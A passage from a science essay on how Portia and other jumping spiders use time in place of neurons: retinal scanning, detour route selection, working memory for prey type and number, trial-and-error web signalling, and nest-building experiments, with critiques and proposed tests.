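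Land thought that retinal scanning helped the spider recognise shapes. He proposed that the spider rotates its retinas to line them up with edges at a particular angle, such as another spider's legs, then sweeps them sideways to search for those edges. Earlier experiments had suggested that jumping spiders use the angle of the legs to tell a mate or rival from prey. Jackson and Harland still thought this the best-supported explanation 40 years later, but it does not address how spiders choose routes.

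The retina has four layers of receptors, one behind another, and light reaches the sharpest layer last. The centre of that layer can resolve about 0.2 degrees, or 0.7 millimetres at 20 centimetres. Jackson and Harland say one would expect such acuity from a mammal or a bird. *Portia*'s eyes may be sharper still. In 1980 Williams and McIntyre proposed that a tiny pit in front of the retina acts as a second lens, magnifying the image as in a telescope. Hill's figures for their model of *Portia fimbriata* imply that the finest useful receptor spacing is about 0.04 degrees. Hill doubts the optics are this good, because light spreads out when it passes through such a small lens.

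The sharp image covers very little of the scene. De Agrò and colleagues put each principal eye's field of view at about 5 degrees. *A scanning retina with a narrow field of view*, a conference abstract, reports a field 0.6 degrees wide, barely wider than the full moon, and 21 degrees high. The figures probably differ because the retina is boomerang-shaped, so it is much narrower at some heights than its overall width.

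A rough calculation suggests that moving its retina lets the spider cover a scene with far fewer receptors. According to Hill, Land saw the eye tubes swing through about 48 degrees horizontally. With one receptor every 0.2 degrees, a layer 0.6 degrees wide and 21 degrees high would need about 315 receptors. A fixed layer covering all 48 degrees at the same spacing would need about 25,000, more than the total number of neurons in the brain of the tiny spider *Rayforstia*. The real numbers will differ, because receptors are more widely spaced away from the centre and the retina may be wider than 0.6 degrees. Even if the moving retina were 5 degrees wide, a fixed one would need about ten times as many receptors.

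Scanning therefore takes the spider more time, but it lets the spider see with fewer receptors and a smaller retina, which saves space in its very small head. We can't tell from this calculation whether the rest of its brain also trades time for neurons.

To join its glimpses together, the brain must also keep track of where the eyes are pointing, but nobody has found sensors that detect the position of the eye tubes. Hill thinks the brain most likely keeps a copy of the commands it sends to the eye muscles, as vertebrate brains do.

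A jumping spider can also inspect a route with its retinas before it turns its body. Hill describes a video of a *Colonus sylvanus*, a jumping spider so transparent that its eye tubes show through its head. While it faced a spider hanging below a blade of grass, its right eye tube swung to point that eye at the stem leading up to the blade. Its body then turned slowly towards the stem, which it climbed to reach its prey. This is a single case, but it shows that researchers who record only body turns can miss a spider's first look at a route.

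### Following the route by eye

In *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata* (1999), Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew tested how *Portia* inspects possible routes. They gave spiders three kinds of detour. In one, both routes led to the lure. In the other two, a gap made one route impassable. They analysed scanning as body movement, looking at how the spiders turned to face different parts of the apparatus.

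When only one route was complete, the spiders looked along both routes at first, but mainly along the complete one by the end of the inspection. They then overwhelmingly headed for the route they had faced most, and they chose the complete route significantly more often than the incomplete one.

The spiders seemed to follow two rules when choosing where to look. While looking along a horizontal part of a route, away from the lure, a spider kept turning in the same direction. When it reached the end of that part, it turned back towards the lure. A gap in the route therefore ended the look early and sent the spider's gaze back to where it had started.

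The simplest procedure that would produce these results has four steps:

1. Face the prey.
2. Look along whatever connects to it, moving away from the prey.
3. If the connection breaks, go back to the prey and start again. If it continues, keep following it.
4. Set off towards the route that got the most attention.

Suppose a spider picks one of two routes at random each time it looks away from the prey, looks back at the prey whenever it meets the gap, and stays with the complete route once it finds it. The chance that it has found the complete route is 1/2 after one look, 3/4 after two, and 1 − (1/2)ⁿ after *n* looks, or about 97% after five. This matches the observed shift from looking at both routes to looking mostly at one, even though the imaginary spider never compares the routes or remembers which it has tried. Tarsitano and Andrew did not make this calculation, and real spiders no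 doubt look away from the complete route now and then. But the calculation shows that extra time can improve a choice without extra memory.

Starting from the prey also saves work on a branching plant. On a path with ten forks, a spider working up from the base would have to consider 1,024 routes. If it starts at the prey and works down, only one way leads towards the base at each fork, so it follows just ten sections of stem. This shortcut fails if branches cross or form loops, or if leaves hide the joins. Where it works, the spider avoids the long search that would make a small brain slow.

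The rule is simple only if the spider can already see what connects to what. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* (Lewicki, Olshausen and colleagues, 2014) uses jumping spiders as one example of animals that have to interpret ambiguous scenes. It quotes an account of early work on computer vision, in which important edges often didn't show up as changes in brightness and textured surfaces produced many false edges. A vine among other vines is much harder to follow by eye than a rod in a laboratory, and most of the computation may go into seeing the vine as one continuous path.

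*Portia* also makes some choices while walking. In Tarsitano's 2006 study, seven of the 26 spiders switched away from the side they had last faced. Few should have switched if they had settled everything in advance. But if the last look had made no difference, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* quotes what appears to be the same study as saying that *Portia* "plans the initial stage of its detour by scanning the possible route". That leaves the later stages for the spider to work out on the way.

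### Whether the rule is a form of planning

A spider that follows this rule is planning in Cross and Jackson's sense, but not in the stricter sense used by Espinosa and colleagues, because it looks along the real route instead of imagining journeys and comparing their results.

Scanning also resembles trial and error, except that the spider makes its errors while looking, when a mistake wastes only a few seconds, rather than while walking, when it could lose a meal or be killed. Dennett's distinction between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures is hard to apply to an animal that tries things out by looking.

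*The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, a review of detour experiments, treats tasks in which the goal disappears from view as tests of working memory and route planning, because the animal arguably has to remember where the goal is. *Portia*'s choice of pole doesn't prove that it remembers the goal's position, because remembering the pole would be enough.

Experiments could test whether the spider only follows the rule or also considers whether it can make the journey. One experiment could offer a route with a gap that the spider could easily jump. The spider should reject this route if it turns back at every gap, but accept it if it works out what it can physically do. Another experiment could let the spider learn that a material is slippery, then connect the prey by an unbroken path to a pole of that material, too slippery to climb. If the spider still chose that pole, it would probably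 be following the connection without considering the journey.

### Why the inspection takes so long

The narrow retina accounts for some of the time, but probably not most of it. If the retinas can sweep 48 degrees while the body stays still, the spider can cover a full circle from eight body positions. One full cycle of retinal scanning takes 5 to 15 seconds, so the spider could look all the way round in 40 seconds to two minutes. Cross and Jackson required the spider to face the scene for four minutes, which is enough time for 120 to 240 sideways sweeps. Land's timings come from other salticids, and *Portia* may move its retinas more slowly or need several looks at different heights. Even so, it seems to have time to look at everything more than once.

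Dangerous prey is another possible cause. *Interpopulation variation in the risk-related decisions of Portia labiata* (2002) compared spiders from two places in the Philippines. (Later papers call both populations *Portia occidentalis*.) At Los Baños, *Portia* lives alongside a spitting spider that specialises in eating jumping spiders, and it sometimes takes the direct route to the egg-carrying females, which are safer. *Portia* from Sagada, where there are no spitting spiders, doesn't make this adjustment. The two populations belong to the same species and presumably have about as many neurons, yet they differ in when they take the slower detour. This is a difference in route rather than inspection time, but it shows that *Portia* can be slow because its prey is dangerous.

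Stealth may also help explain slow scanning. The *Colonus* in Hill's video turned slowly and lowered its profile on the side facing its prey. A hunter that avoids sudden movements will inspect a scene slowly, because it must turn its body for each new view. Stealth matters less against web spiders, which see poorly, than against other jumping spiders. But a habit of moving slowly could persist in the laboratory, even when the prey is a dead spider on a pin.

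Uncertainty can also lengthen an inspection. *Minding the gap* describes nocturnal bull ants that stop on the way to a goal and scan by turning their bodies. They normally scanned mostly at the start of a trip. When the surrounding view changed substantially, they scanned much more and also stopped along the route, but the scanning declined again over repeated trips. Changes in neuron number can't explain this, so the amount of scanning must depend on how well the ant knows the scene. Every *Portia* in the detour experiments was seeing the apparatus for the first time, so unfamiliarity may have lengthened their scanning too.

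Long scanning doesn't necessarily involve elaborate thought, either. *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits* presents a model in which a type of circuit found in many insects produces pauses and quick turns like those of ants. The researchers compared the model with film of red honeypot ants but didn't adjust it to fit the measurements precisely. Spiders' brains are organised differently, so the model may not apply to them, but it shows how an animal could appear to deliberate while its steering circuit was only sampling different directions.

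None of this rules out a shortage of neurons. A spider with little working memory might have to look back at the prey repeatedly because it can't hold much of the scene at once, and returning to the lure at every gap is consistent with this. Cross and colleagues make a related suggestion about counting. Primates shown a few objects usually respond within seconds, while *Portia* usually takes a minute or longer, perhaps because it picks out the objects slowly, one by one. But we would expect the same delay from a cautious spider with plenty of memory. The scanning studies therefore don't directly support the claim that the spider is slow because it has few neurons.

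### Testing what the time is for

The detour experiments let the spiders decide how long to look. Comparing quick and slow spiders afterwards can't show whether looking longer helps, because a spider that looks longer may also be hungrier or more motivated. Comparisons between species, such as *Marpissa marina* and *Trite planiceps*, have a similar weakness, because the species may differ in ability as well as in scanning time.

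A better experiment would assign viewing times at random. A *Portia* would stand on a tower facing one complete and one broken route, and a shutter would hide both after 30 seconds, two minutes or eight minutes. The experimenters would then remove the prey and record which pole the spider went to. *Portia* has waited in front of a lowered shutter for 90 seconds in other experiments, so the method is practical. About 60 choices per group would usually be enough to detect an improvement from 70% to 90% correct. If fewer than half the spiders chose, as in 1997, the three groups would need 400 spiders or more in total, which is fewer than the 624 that Tarsitano and Jackson tested.

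If accuracy kept rising up to eight minutes, the spiders would be using the time to solve the problem. If they did as well after 30 seconds as after eight minutes, most of the usual wait would have some other purpose. Further experiments could then change one possible cause at a time, while letting the spiders look for as long as they liked:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
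|---|---|---|
| Narrow retina | Cover one principal eye | Longer inspection, similar accuracy |
| Stealth | Use prey with good or poor eyesight | Slower turns when the prey sees well |
| Danger | Use armed or harmless prey on the same routes | Longer inspection of armed prey |
| Uncertainty | Let some spiders see the apparatus beforehand | Shorter inspection of a familiar scene |
| Few neurons | Compare species with known neuron counts and similar eyes | Species with fewer neurons need longer to reach the same accuracy |

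The last comparison isn't possible until someone counts salticid neurons, but comparing young spiders with adults would be an easier test. Hill cites evidence that a salticid gains no new neurons after it leaves the egg sac and that juveniles have about as many visual receptors as adults. If young and adult *Portia* needed very different amounts of time to choose correctly, the number of neurons could not explain the difference.

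## Remembering the kind and number of prey

A spider that inspects a scene piece by piece gains little from the later pieces if it has forgotten the earlier ones. In the detour experiments, *Portia* needed to remember little, perhaps only which of two poles to walk to. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson have also tested its memory of the prey itself, first for the kind of spider it saw and then for the number.

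Both studies test for expectancy violation, a change in behaviour when what appears differs from what the animal saw before. Researchers often use this test with babies too young to speak. They show the baby a scene, hide it, sometimes alter it, and time how long the baby looks when the scene reappears. Longer looks at altered scenes suggest that the baby kept the original in working memory, which holds information briefly for use in a current task. For *Portia*, Cross and Jackson recorded whether the spider continued its hunt.

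### A different spider behind the shutter

Cross and Jackson (2013), in *Specialised use of working memory by Portia africana, a spider-eating salticid*, put each spider on a ramp facing a dead-spider lure about five centimetres beyond the end. Once the *Portia* had stood at the end of the ramp and faced the lure for 30 seconds, they lowered a shutter for 90 seconds. Behind the shutter, they removed the lure from its pin and attached either the same lure or a different one, so that the handling was the same in both cases. They then raised the shutter and gave the spider five minutes to leap. Each spider took part once, and none had met these prey species before.

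Significantly fewer spiders leapt when the kind of prey had changed. This held for swaps between two species of *Argyrodes*, between *Pycnacantha* and *Arachnura*, and between the brown and yellow forms of a single *Arachnura* species, in either order. When the experimenters only turned the prey by 90 or 180 degrees, none of the eight comparisons reached the study's threshold for significance.

The study charts the attack rates but doesn't give percentages. The test statistics and group sizes (35 or 50 spiders) give a rough estimate of the differences. If about half of the spiders attacked overall, replacing *Arachnura* with *Pycnacantha* cut the attack rate by around 60 percentage points, and replacing yellow *Arachnura* with brown cut it by a little under 30.

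One orientation effect was nearly as large as that smaller effect, but its p-value of 0.04 missed the threshold of 0.017, which allowed for repeated testing. Eight tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 28% of the time, so this is poor evidence that orientation matters. Still, the gap between the weakest colour effect and the largest orientation effect is narrower than the labels "significant" and "not significant" imply.

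A preference for certain prey can't explain the results, because spiders that saw the same lure twice attacked the different kinds at similar rates. It is less clear which features the spiders remembered. In the pairing of *Arachnura* with *Pycnacantha*, the *Arachnura* were eight millimetres long and the *Pycnacantha* only five, so size may have helped. The experimenters matched the brown and yellow forms closely in size and shape, which leaves colour or brightness as the feature the spiders could have used.

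The spiders were no slower to attack prey that had been turned on its side, which suggests that they were not comparing it with a stored picture. The turned prey should have failed to match a fixed picture, and rotating the picture mentally should have taken time. Cross and Jackson think that a brief look activates an innate representation of that type of prey. If so, working memory need hold only a label. Picking one type out of 16, for example, takes four yes-or-no answers, or four bits, however much detail the brain uses to recognise each type.

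The claim that the categories are innate is still a guess. The spiders had up to three minutes on the ramp as well as the 30 seconds at the end, which may have been long enough to learn what the prey looked like. Experimenters could repeat the test using prey spiders from another continent, which *P. africana*'s ancestors never hunted. If its memory depends on innate categories, *P. africana* should do worse with this prey.

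The spiders that attacked a changed prey leapt as quickly as those that saw the same prey again. If *Portia* generally took longer over harder problems, one would expect it to hesitate here. Cross and Jackson suspect that the ramp was too exposed for a spider to stand and work out what it was looking at, so it either leapt or left. They predict that spiders will hesitate if the apparatus offers cover.

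### One, two and many

Cross and Jackson (2017) used juvenile *P. africana* five millimetres long for the number experiments in *Representation of different exact numbers of prey by a spider-eating predator*. Each spider stood on a tower in a pan of water and looked at a scene containing one to six prey. To reach them it had to climb down, cross a walkway and climb a second tower, whose opaque walls hid the scene. During that climb the experimenters removed the prey and put back either the same number or a different number. At the top the spider saw the scene again and could either cross a ramp to the prey or give up.

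Cross and colleagues list the changes in the number of prey that made spiders less likely to cross than when the number stayed the same. The order made no difference.

| Numbers of prey seen | Ratio | Fewer spiders crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1:2 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1:3 | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | 1:4 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 2:3 | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | 1:2 | Yes |
| 2 and 6 | 1:3 | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 3:4 | No |
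| 3 and 6 | 1:2 | No |

*Portia* seems to treat one and two as separate numbers and three or more as "many". This pattern doesn't fit the approximate sense of number that many animals have. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* (Gatto, Loukola and Agrillo, 2021) explains that this sense depends on ratio, so five and ten are easier to tell apart than five and six. A spider relying on it should tell three from six as easily as one from two, and more easily than two from three. The results look more like object tracking, in which an animal keeps a separate record of each item and can hold only about three or four records at once.

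Up to 21 minutes passed between the spider's views from the two towers, but it may not have had to remember the number of prey for that long. *Portia* lost sight of the prey for only about a minute, according to *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*. If it could see them from the walkway, it could refresh its memory on the way. The 90 seconds behind the shutter are better evidence of how long the spider can remember. Honeybees can remember a simple visual pattern for a much shorter time, five seconds according to the same review, although they had a different task.

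### Simpler explanations

A spider could pass some of these tests without any notion of number by remembering only how much prey-coloured area it saw, since two prey cover more of the scene than one. Cross and Jackson checked this by changing the size of the prey but not their number, and the spiders were no less inclined to finish. Rearranging the prey also had no effect, so the spiders weren't simply matching a remembered pattern of positions.

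The failures in the table are further evidence that the spiders weren't comparing the total area of the prey. Going from three prey to six doubles the area, just as going from one to two does, and adds three times as much. The same is true of the total length of the outlines, or anything else that grows in proportion to the number of prey. To explain the results, such a measure would have to stop growing at about three prey and ignore the size of each one, which would make it close to a count of objects.

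Finding no effect of size is weaker evidence than finding an effect of number, and a bigger change in size might have mattered. Researchers have also had to reconsider similar experiments with honeybees, because the bees could have solved the tasks using the fineness of the visual pattern rather than the number of items.

A general dislike of novelty does not explain the results well, because new sizes, arrangements and orientations did not measurably deter the spiders, and neither did an increase from three prey to six. A preference for more or fewer prey also cannot explain why they gave up regardless of which number they saw first.

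"Expectancy" may still be too strong a word. A spider could remember what it last saw and lose interest when the new view doesn't match, without having predicted anything. It would still need to remember the kind or number of prey, so this reading weakens only the claim about expectation.

The spiders may also be able to tell three from six but not care, because a hunter facing three dangerous spiders may have nothing to gain from knowing whether there are more. They did care about the change from two to six, however, so large groups don't make them completely indifferent to number. Small numbers also matter to *P. africana* in a different setting. Gatto and colleagues describe a study in which it preferred to settle near prey where one rival was already waiting, rather than none, two or three.

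### At a glance or one by one

People can tell at once that a table has three cups on it. Psychologists call this subitizing, a word that Kaufman and Lord coined in 1949. According to Anobile (2019), people generally make such judgements quickly and without errors for up to about four to six items, and are slower and less accurate with more.

*Portia*'s range is similar, but Cross and colleagues reject the label, partly because the spider responds so slowly. Subitizing is also supposed to happen automatically, before attention settles on any one item, while *Portia* inspects a scene methodically. They propose that it stores a separate representation of each prey as it picks them out one by one. (Gatto and colleagues attribute a subitizing explanation to the earlier study of prey type, but that study was not about number and did not propose one.)

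Caution could also explain the delay, and the secondary eyes might pick out two or three prey at the same time, before the principal eyes examine any of them.

Inspection time could help distinguish the two accounts. If the spider picks out prey one at a time, each additional prey should lengthen the inspection by about the same amount, at least up to three. If it perceives them all at once, inspecting one, two or three prey should take about the same time. An eye tracker could show whether the spider points its retinas at each prey in turn, and experimenters could then hide the scene before the retinas reach the last prey to see whether the spider misses it.

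### Infants, monkeys and adding up

In the Royal Society's *Can spiders really count* (2017), an interview about the number experiments, Cross and Jackson compare *Portia* with human infants, who can also be said to count one, two and many. The similarity applies only to small numbers. Wood and Spelke (2005) describe experiments in which six-month-old babies distinguished 8 dots from 16, so babies also seem to have an approximate sense of large numbers. *Portia* showed no sign of this sense when it failed to distinguish three from six, which is the same ratio.

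Experiments with monkeys have also been more demanding than those with *Portia*. Hauser and Carey (2003), in *Spontaneous representations of small numbers of objects by rhesus macaques*, placed aubergines behind a screen one at a time while a monkey watched, then removed the screen. The monkeys looked longer when the number was impossible, such as three when only two had been placed there. They had never seen the whole group together, so they had to update what they remembered as each aubergine was added. *Portia* saw all its prey at once and only had to compare one scene with another.

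If *Portia* makes up for a small brain by working in sequence, as claimed, it must be able to store a result, change it and store it again. The experiments on kind and number show that *Portia* can store a result and compare it with something new, but they don't test whether it can change a stored result. To test this, experimenters could show it one prey, hide that prey, show a second somewhere else, and then reveal one, two or three together.

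### What the limit at three implies

Doing a task in slow steps requires memory for partial results, and the amount depends on the method. A spider could count prey by sweeping its gaze from left to right and adding one to a running total at each one. The direction of its gaze would mark which prey it had already counted, so it would have to remember only the total. Distinguishing every number from one to six takes about 2.6 bits, only one more than the 1.6 needed to distinguish one, two and many, but it takes twice as many looks as counting to three.

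*Portia* can spend minutes on an inspection, so this would be an easy improvement, yet it doesn't seem to make it. It may have no use for larger numbers. Or, as Cross and colleagues propose, it may store each prey separately instead of keeping a running total. Each prey would then take up a place in memory. If there were only three places, a scene with six prey would fill memory just as a scene with three would. Looking for longer wouldn't help *Portia* tell them apart, because it would have no room to store more prey.

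To pass the tests, the spider needs to hold less than seven bits in working memory, enough for a choice between two poles, one of 16 kinds of prey and a number from one, two or many. It may remember more than this minimum, but nobody has shown that it holds all three at once. In the interview, Cross and Jackson said they next wanted to find out whether *Portia* can keep track of the number of prey and the number of rivals at the same time. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Do spiders count?* (2021) announced a further project by Cross on what numbers mean to jumping spiders.

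### Telling one spider from another

Jumping spiders may be able to keep more in long-term memory. In *Individual recognition in a jumping spider (Phidippus regius)*, Dahl and Cheng (2025) placed pairs of spiders face to face in separate clear-sided boxes. The spiders in each pair could see each other for seven minutes, and then a screen blocked their view for three. Each spider then saw either the same neighbour or a different one. An overhead camera recorded the distance between the two spiders, which Dahl and Cheng used as a measure of interest.

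The 20 spiders in the first experiment tended to keep farther from a neighbour they had just seen and to come closer to a different one. The difference faded over three one-hour sessions, in which each spider kept meeting the same three others. Either the spiders had come to know all three or they were getting tired. To find out which, Dahl and Cheng ran 16 more spiders through the same sessions and introduced a stranger at the end. The spiders' interest rebounded more strongly than it had when one familiar neighbour replaced another in the same session. Dahl and Cheng concluded that the spiders remembered individuals for an hour or more.

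The journal's editors and reviewers rated the evidence that spiders distinguish familiar from unfamiliar individuals as "solid", but the evidence for individual recognition and long-term memory as "incomplete". A spider can notice a change of neighbour by remembering only some feature of the last one, such as its size. The rebound could come from a single general memory of what the familiar spiders looked like, rather than three separate memories. Every spider met a stranger in the final trial, so the experiment had no comparison group that met a familiar neighbour at that point. The distance between two spiders also depends on both of them, so one curious spider can make the pair look interested.

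A more demanding test would give the spider a reason to treat two equally familiar neighbours differently, for example by letting one of them beat it in a contest. If the spider later avoided only the winner, familiarity alone could not explain the choice.

If the memories do last for hours, they last longer than any single inspection, and a jumping spider may be able to hold more than two or three of them at once. But the spiders had seven minutes with each neighbour, so the experiment doesn't show that they can form such memories quickly enough to use them for the intermediate steps of a plan.

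## Trial and error in webs, water and nest building

In the detour experiments, *Portia* looked before it moved. In another spider's web, it often tries something, sees what happens and adjusts. This can take as long as a careful inspection, but it demands less of the brain because the spider doesn't have to predict the result of an action before trying it.

### Plucking another spider's web

*Portia* plucks another spider's web to control the resident, a tactic biologists call aggressive mimicry. Some of its signals resemble the struggles of a small trapped insect and bring the resident within reach. *Portia* can signal with any of its eight legs and two palps (short limbs beside the mouth), moving each one independently and in different ways. The ten limbs allow 1,023 combinations of moving limbs, not counting differences in speed, force or rhythm.

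*Portia* hunts so many kinds of spider that natural selection is unlikely to have supplied a ready-made signal for each. Jackson and Wilcox (1993), in *Spider Flexibly Chooses Aggressive Mimicry Signals for Different Prey*, presented evidence from observation and experiment that it finds signals by trial and error. Researchers call the method generate-and-test:

1. Make a signal on the silk.
2. See how the resident responds.
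3. If the response is useful, repeat the signal.
4. If it isn't, try a different signal and go back to step 2.

*Reliance on trial and error signal derivation by Portia africana* (Jackson and Nelson, 2011) added *P. africana* to the three species already known to derive signals by trial and error.

The spider needs some way to recognise a useful response, and what is useful depends on the prey. According to *Extended spider cognition*, jumping spiders in an orb web provoke small resident spiders into a full attack on an insect that isn't there. They draw larger, more dangerous residents to the edge of the web with signals that don't provoke a full attack. The jumping spider therefore combines trial and error with a judgement about the resident's size and danger.

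Trial and error needs very little memory. Suppose, as an invented example, that only one of 20 signals works on a particular resident. A spider that picks signals at random and forgets its failures will need 20 tries on average, while one that remembers every failure will need 10.5. The ratio is close to two for any large set of signals, so a forgetful spider can make up for its poor memory by taking about twice as long.

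The main drawback of trial and error is danger, since each wrong signal goes to an animal that may attack. In laboratory tests, *P. fimbriata* from Queensland pursued web spiders for a median of 16 minutes, against five minutes for other *Portia*, and the longest pursuit lasted nearly ten hours. Counting all kinds of prey, the Queensland spiders died in 0.06% of their pursuits, compared with 2.1% for *P. labiata* and 1.7% for *P. schultzi*. The Queensland spiders are also less ready to leap into a web, so their slowness may not be why they survive more often. Nothing suggests that they have fewer neurons than their relatives, and caution is the more likely reason for their longer pursuits.

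### Trying things out and thinking them through

Daniel Dennett's scheme distinguishes creatures by where trial and error takes place. In Darwinian creatures it happens over generations, in Skinnerian creatures during an animal's own life, and in Popperian creatures inside the head, where a bad idea can fail without harming the animal. Dennett's fourth type, the Gregorian creature, also uses tools for thinking, above all language. Cross and colleagues expect the boundaries between the types to blur in real animals.

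They certainly blur in *Portia*, which behaves like a Skinnerian creature in a web and, if Cross and colleagues are right, like a Popperian one on top of a tower. This may be because the two problems differ. From the tower, the spider can see the whole route, which stays still while it looks. In the web, the outcome depends on how another spider will react, which may vary with its species, size and hunger. To test signals internally, *Portia* would need a fairly good model of the resident spider, whereas it can pluck the silk and observe how the resident reacts.

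A brain with few neurons might favour the second approach because it doesn't have to store the model. But the approach also suits a large brain when prediction is hard and mistakes do little harm, as when people try the keys on a ring one by one. Seeing which small-brained spiders use trial and error on an unfamiliar problem can help show whether small brains resort to it.

### Escaping from an island

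Robert Jackson and his colleagues designed such a problem. They put a spider on a small island in a tray of water. An atoll surrounded the island, with more water between the atoll and the edge of the tray. To leave the island, the spider could swim the whole distance, lowering its forelegs onto the water, pushing off and rowing with its legs spread. Or it could leap about halfway and swim the rest.

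The experimenters decided at random which method would succeed. If the spider chose that method, they helped it to the atoll by making waves behind it with a small plastic scoop. If it chose the other, they used waves to push it back to the island. They recorded whether it used the same method on its next attempt. There is no evidence that *Portia* regularly crosses water in the wild, and no wild spider has encountered the experimenters' rule.

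*Trial-and-error solving of a confinement problem by a jumping spider* (Jackson, Carter and Tarsitano, 2001) reports the first of these experiments with *P. fimbriata*. Spiders usually repeated their method if they had reached the atoll and switched if they had ended up back on the island.

The switching after failures is more informative than the repetition after successes. Suppose that spiders ignore the outcome and choose afresh each time. If they choose to swim nine times out of ten, they will repeat their first choice 82% of the time, after failures as well as successes, so frequent repetition after a success proves little. But they can't switch on more than half of their second attempts, whatever their preference. If most spiders switch after a failure and most repeat after a success, the outcome must matter to them.

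*Portia* from Los Baños in the Philippines passed this test too. About three quarters of those that failed at first switched to the other method, but few of the spiders from Sagada did. *Geographic Variation in a Spider's Ability to Solve a Confinement Problem* (2006) reports that the Los Baños spiders were significantly better at both repeating successes and abandoning failures. The Sagada spiders still made little use of trial and error in a second experiment, in which the first choice always failed and the spiders got repeated chances to respond.

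*Portia* from Los Baños also relies more on trial and error to find signals when hunting than *Portia* from Sagada does. Los Baños is lowland rainforest, with a much wider range of prey spiders than the pine forest at Sagada. As with the detours around spitting spiders, a varied and dangerous diet explains the difference better than the number of neurons does.

A later experiment compared nine species from *Portia*'s subfamily, and Cross and colleagues summarise the results:

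| Species | Finds web signals by trial and error? | Solved the island problem? |
|---|---|---|
| *Portia africana*, *P. schultzi* | Yes | Yes |
| *Brettus adonis*, *B. albolimbatus* | Yes | Yes |
| *Cyrba algerina*, *C. ocellata*, *C. simoni* | Yes | Yes |
| *Cocalus gibbosus* | Not known to | No evidence |
| *Paracyrba wanlessi* | Not known to | No evidence |

*Cocalus* is the most interesting species in the table because it also prefers to eat spiders. Its failure suggests that the ability goes with signalling rather than with a preference for eating spiders. However, the seven successful species belong to only three genera, and related species may have inherited the ability from the same ancestor, so they may not be seven independent cases.

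Cross and colleagues suggest that skill at solving new problems is a by-product of the flexible signalling these spiders evolved for hunting. If so, trial and error isn't a general way to compensate for a small brain. All nine species have tiny brains, but two showed no sign of using trial and error.

It is less certain what the successful spiders learned. They made their second attempt from the atoll, while spiders that failed made theirs from the island. A spider could therefore have passed by following the rule "if you are still in the same place, do something else", which requires it to remember only its last action. Experimenters could check this by carrying successful spiders back to the island. Spiders that had linked the method to its result should use it again, while spiders following the simpler rule should switch.

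In *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017) call behaviour plastic if it changes with circumstances, but flexible only if experience can change the rules that govern it. The behaviour of a spider born with the rule "repeat what works, change what doesn't" is plastic in this sense, even when the spider solves a problem that none of its ancestors faced. Mikhalevich and colleagues also object to automatically preferring the simpler explanation, and would consider evidence from evolution and ecology. Here that evidence favours a special skill at trial and error, which need not involve planning.

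### Nineteen hours before building a nest

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem solving in a jumping spider*, make a stronger claim for another salticid, *Toxeus maxillosus*. They concluded that females showed insight and planned their actions when given four unfamiliar settings in which to build a nest, with no training and no other spider to copy. This Southeast Asian species looks and behaves like an ant, is 6.5 millimetres long and weighs about 25 milligrams.

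*Are Jumping Spiders Capable of Innovation?*, by the science writer Betsy Mason, describes two of the tests. In the first, the researchers put 38 newly mated females, one at a time, in a transparent dome above a gauze-covered tray of water. The species prefers to nest in dry, protected corners, and a dome has none. All but two of the spiders built a nest anyway, by stretching a flat layer of silk across part of the dome and building between it and the curved ceiling. The researchers had not seen the species do this before.

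The spiders waited nearly 19 hours on average before they started, and some waited almost 36. The average wait was about twice as long as in a square box. They then worked without a break for another 30 hours on average until they finished, three times as long as in the box. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "consistent with prolonged spatial assessment and prospective planning". They use "insight" to mean that the solution seems to arrive suddenly and the spider then carries it out.

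If they are right, this is a very clear case of a small brain spending time on a problem. But the wait is hard to interpret. In the dataset behind the study, Jiang (2026) defines it as the time from entering the enclosure to starting the nest. The dataset has a separate entry for sleeping, grooming and eating after building began, but none for the hours before. A spider that entered in the morning and waited 19 hours waited through a night. The wait therefore doesn't show how much time the spider spent inspecting the dome, let alone planning.

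Stress could account for part of the delay, since the females had recently mated and the dome put them in the open above water. They may also have been tired. Jiang says the spiders moved to a new test condition once they had completed a recognisable nest, and lists the conditions as tube, corner, leaves and dome. If the females went through them in that order, those in the dome had already put silk and effort into earlier nests.

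The spiders may also have tried to start a nest and failed. A thread that slips off a smooth, curved wall leaves little trace. Unless the researchers counted such a thread as the start of a nest, the hours of supposed planning could include a good deal of trial and error, and the abrupt start would be the first attempt that held.

The simplest explanation is the shape of the dome. A spider that searches for a corner will soon find one in a box but will keep searching in a dome. If it becomes less choosy over time, it will eventually settle for a poor site and start building. It would then delay for a long time and work steadily afterward without having planned anything. Building also took longer in the dome because a nest there needed an extra layer of silk.

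Choosiness doesn't explain why the spiders built the layer, which made a bad site more like a good one and is the most impressive part of the result. But a spider doesn't need to foresee the finished nest to do this. Once a sheet of silk meets the ceiling, the dome has something like a corner, and the spider can then build much as it usually does.

Experimenters could test whether spiders are planning or just lowering their standards by moving them after 15 hours in the dome, some to an identical dome and others to a chamber of a different shape that also lacks corners. A plan for the dome should help only in the identical dome, while a spider that had merely become less choosy should start early in either place.

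In the other test Mason describes, a piece of sponge hung from a string inside the dome. Of 33 spiders, two built no nest, 15 built one without using the sponge and 16 used it. Some lifted it 1.5 centimetres, more than twice their own length, and built in the gap below the ceiling. Others fixed it upright to make a corner or pulled it level to make a floor. Others half rolled it into a cylinder, closed the cylinder with silk and built inside. Wang and colleagues compare this to string-pulling, a standard test in which an animal has to pull a string to bring an object within reach.

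The variety makes a single fixed routine unlikely. But an animal in the usual string-pulling test gets nothing unless it pulls, whereas nearly half of these spiders built a nest without touching the sponge. The lifting could also have happened gradually. If attaching and tightening a thread slightly improves the site, the spider has reason to add another, and the sponge will rise without any plan to raise it. Jumping spiders were also already known to hoist things on silk. Females of *Euryattus*, an Australian genus, nest in rolled dead leaves that they hang from plants.

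Mason thinks the spiders clearly met all four of a standard textbook's requirements for innovation: flexibility, insight, planning and a solution in several steps. The experiments support flexibility and a solution in several steps well. The evidence for insight and planning comes mainly from the timing and from the look of the finished nests, and gradual trial and error could produce both.

Wang and colleagues also propose that long maternal care, rather than a large brain or a long life, may drive the evolution of such abilities. *T. maxillosus* mothers feed their young a milk-like fluid and look after them for up to 38 days, although the young can hunt after 20. The idea is worth testing, but a study of one species can't show whether maternal care drove the evolution of these abilities.

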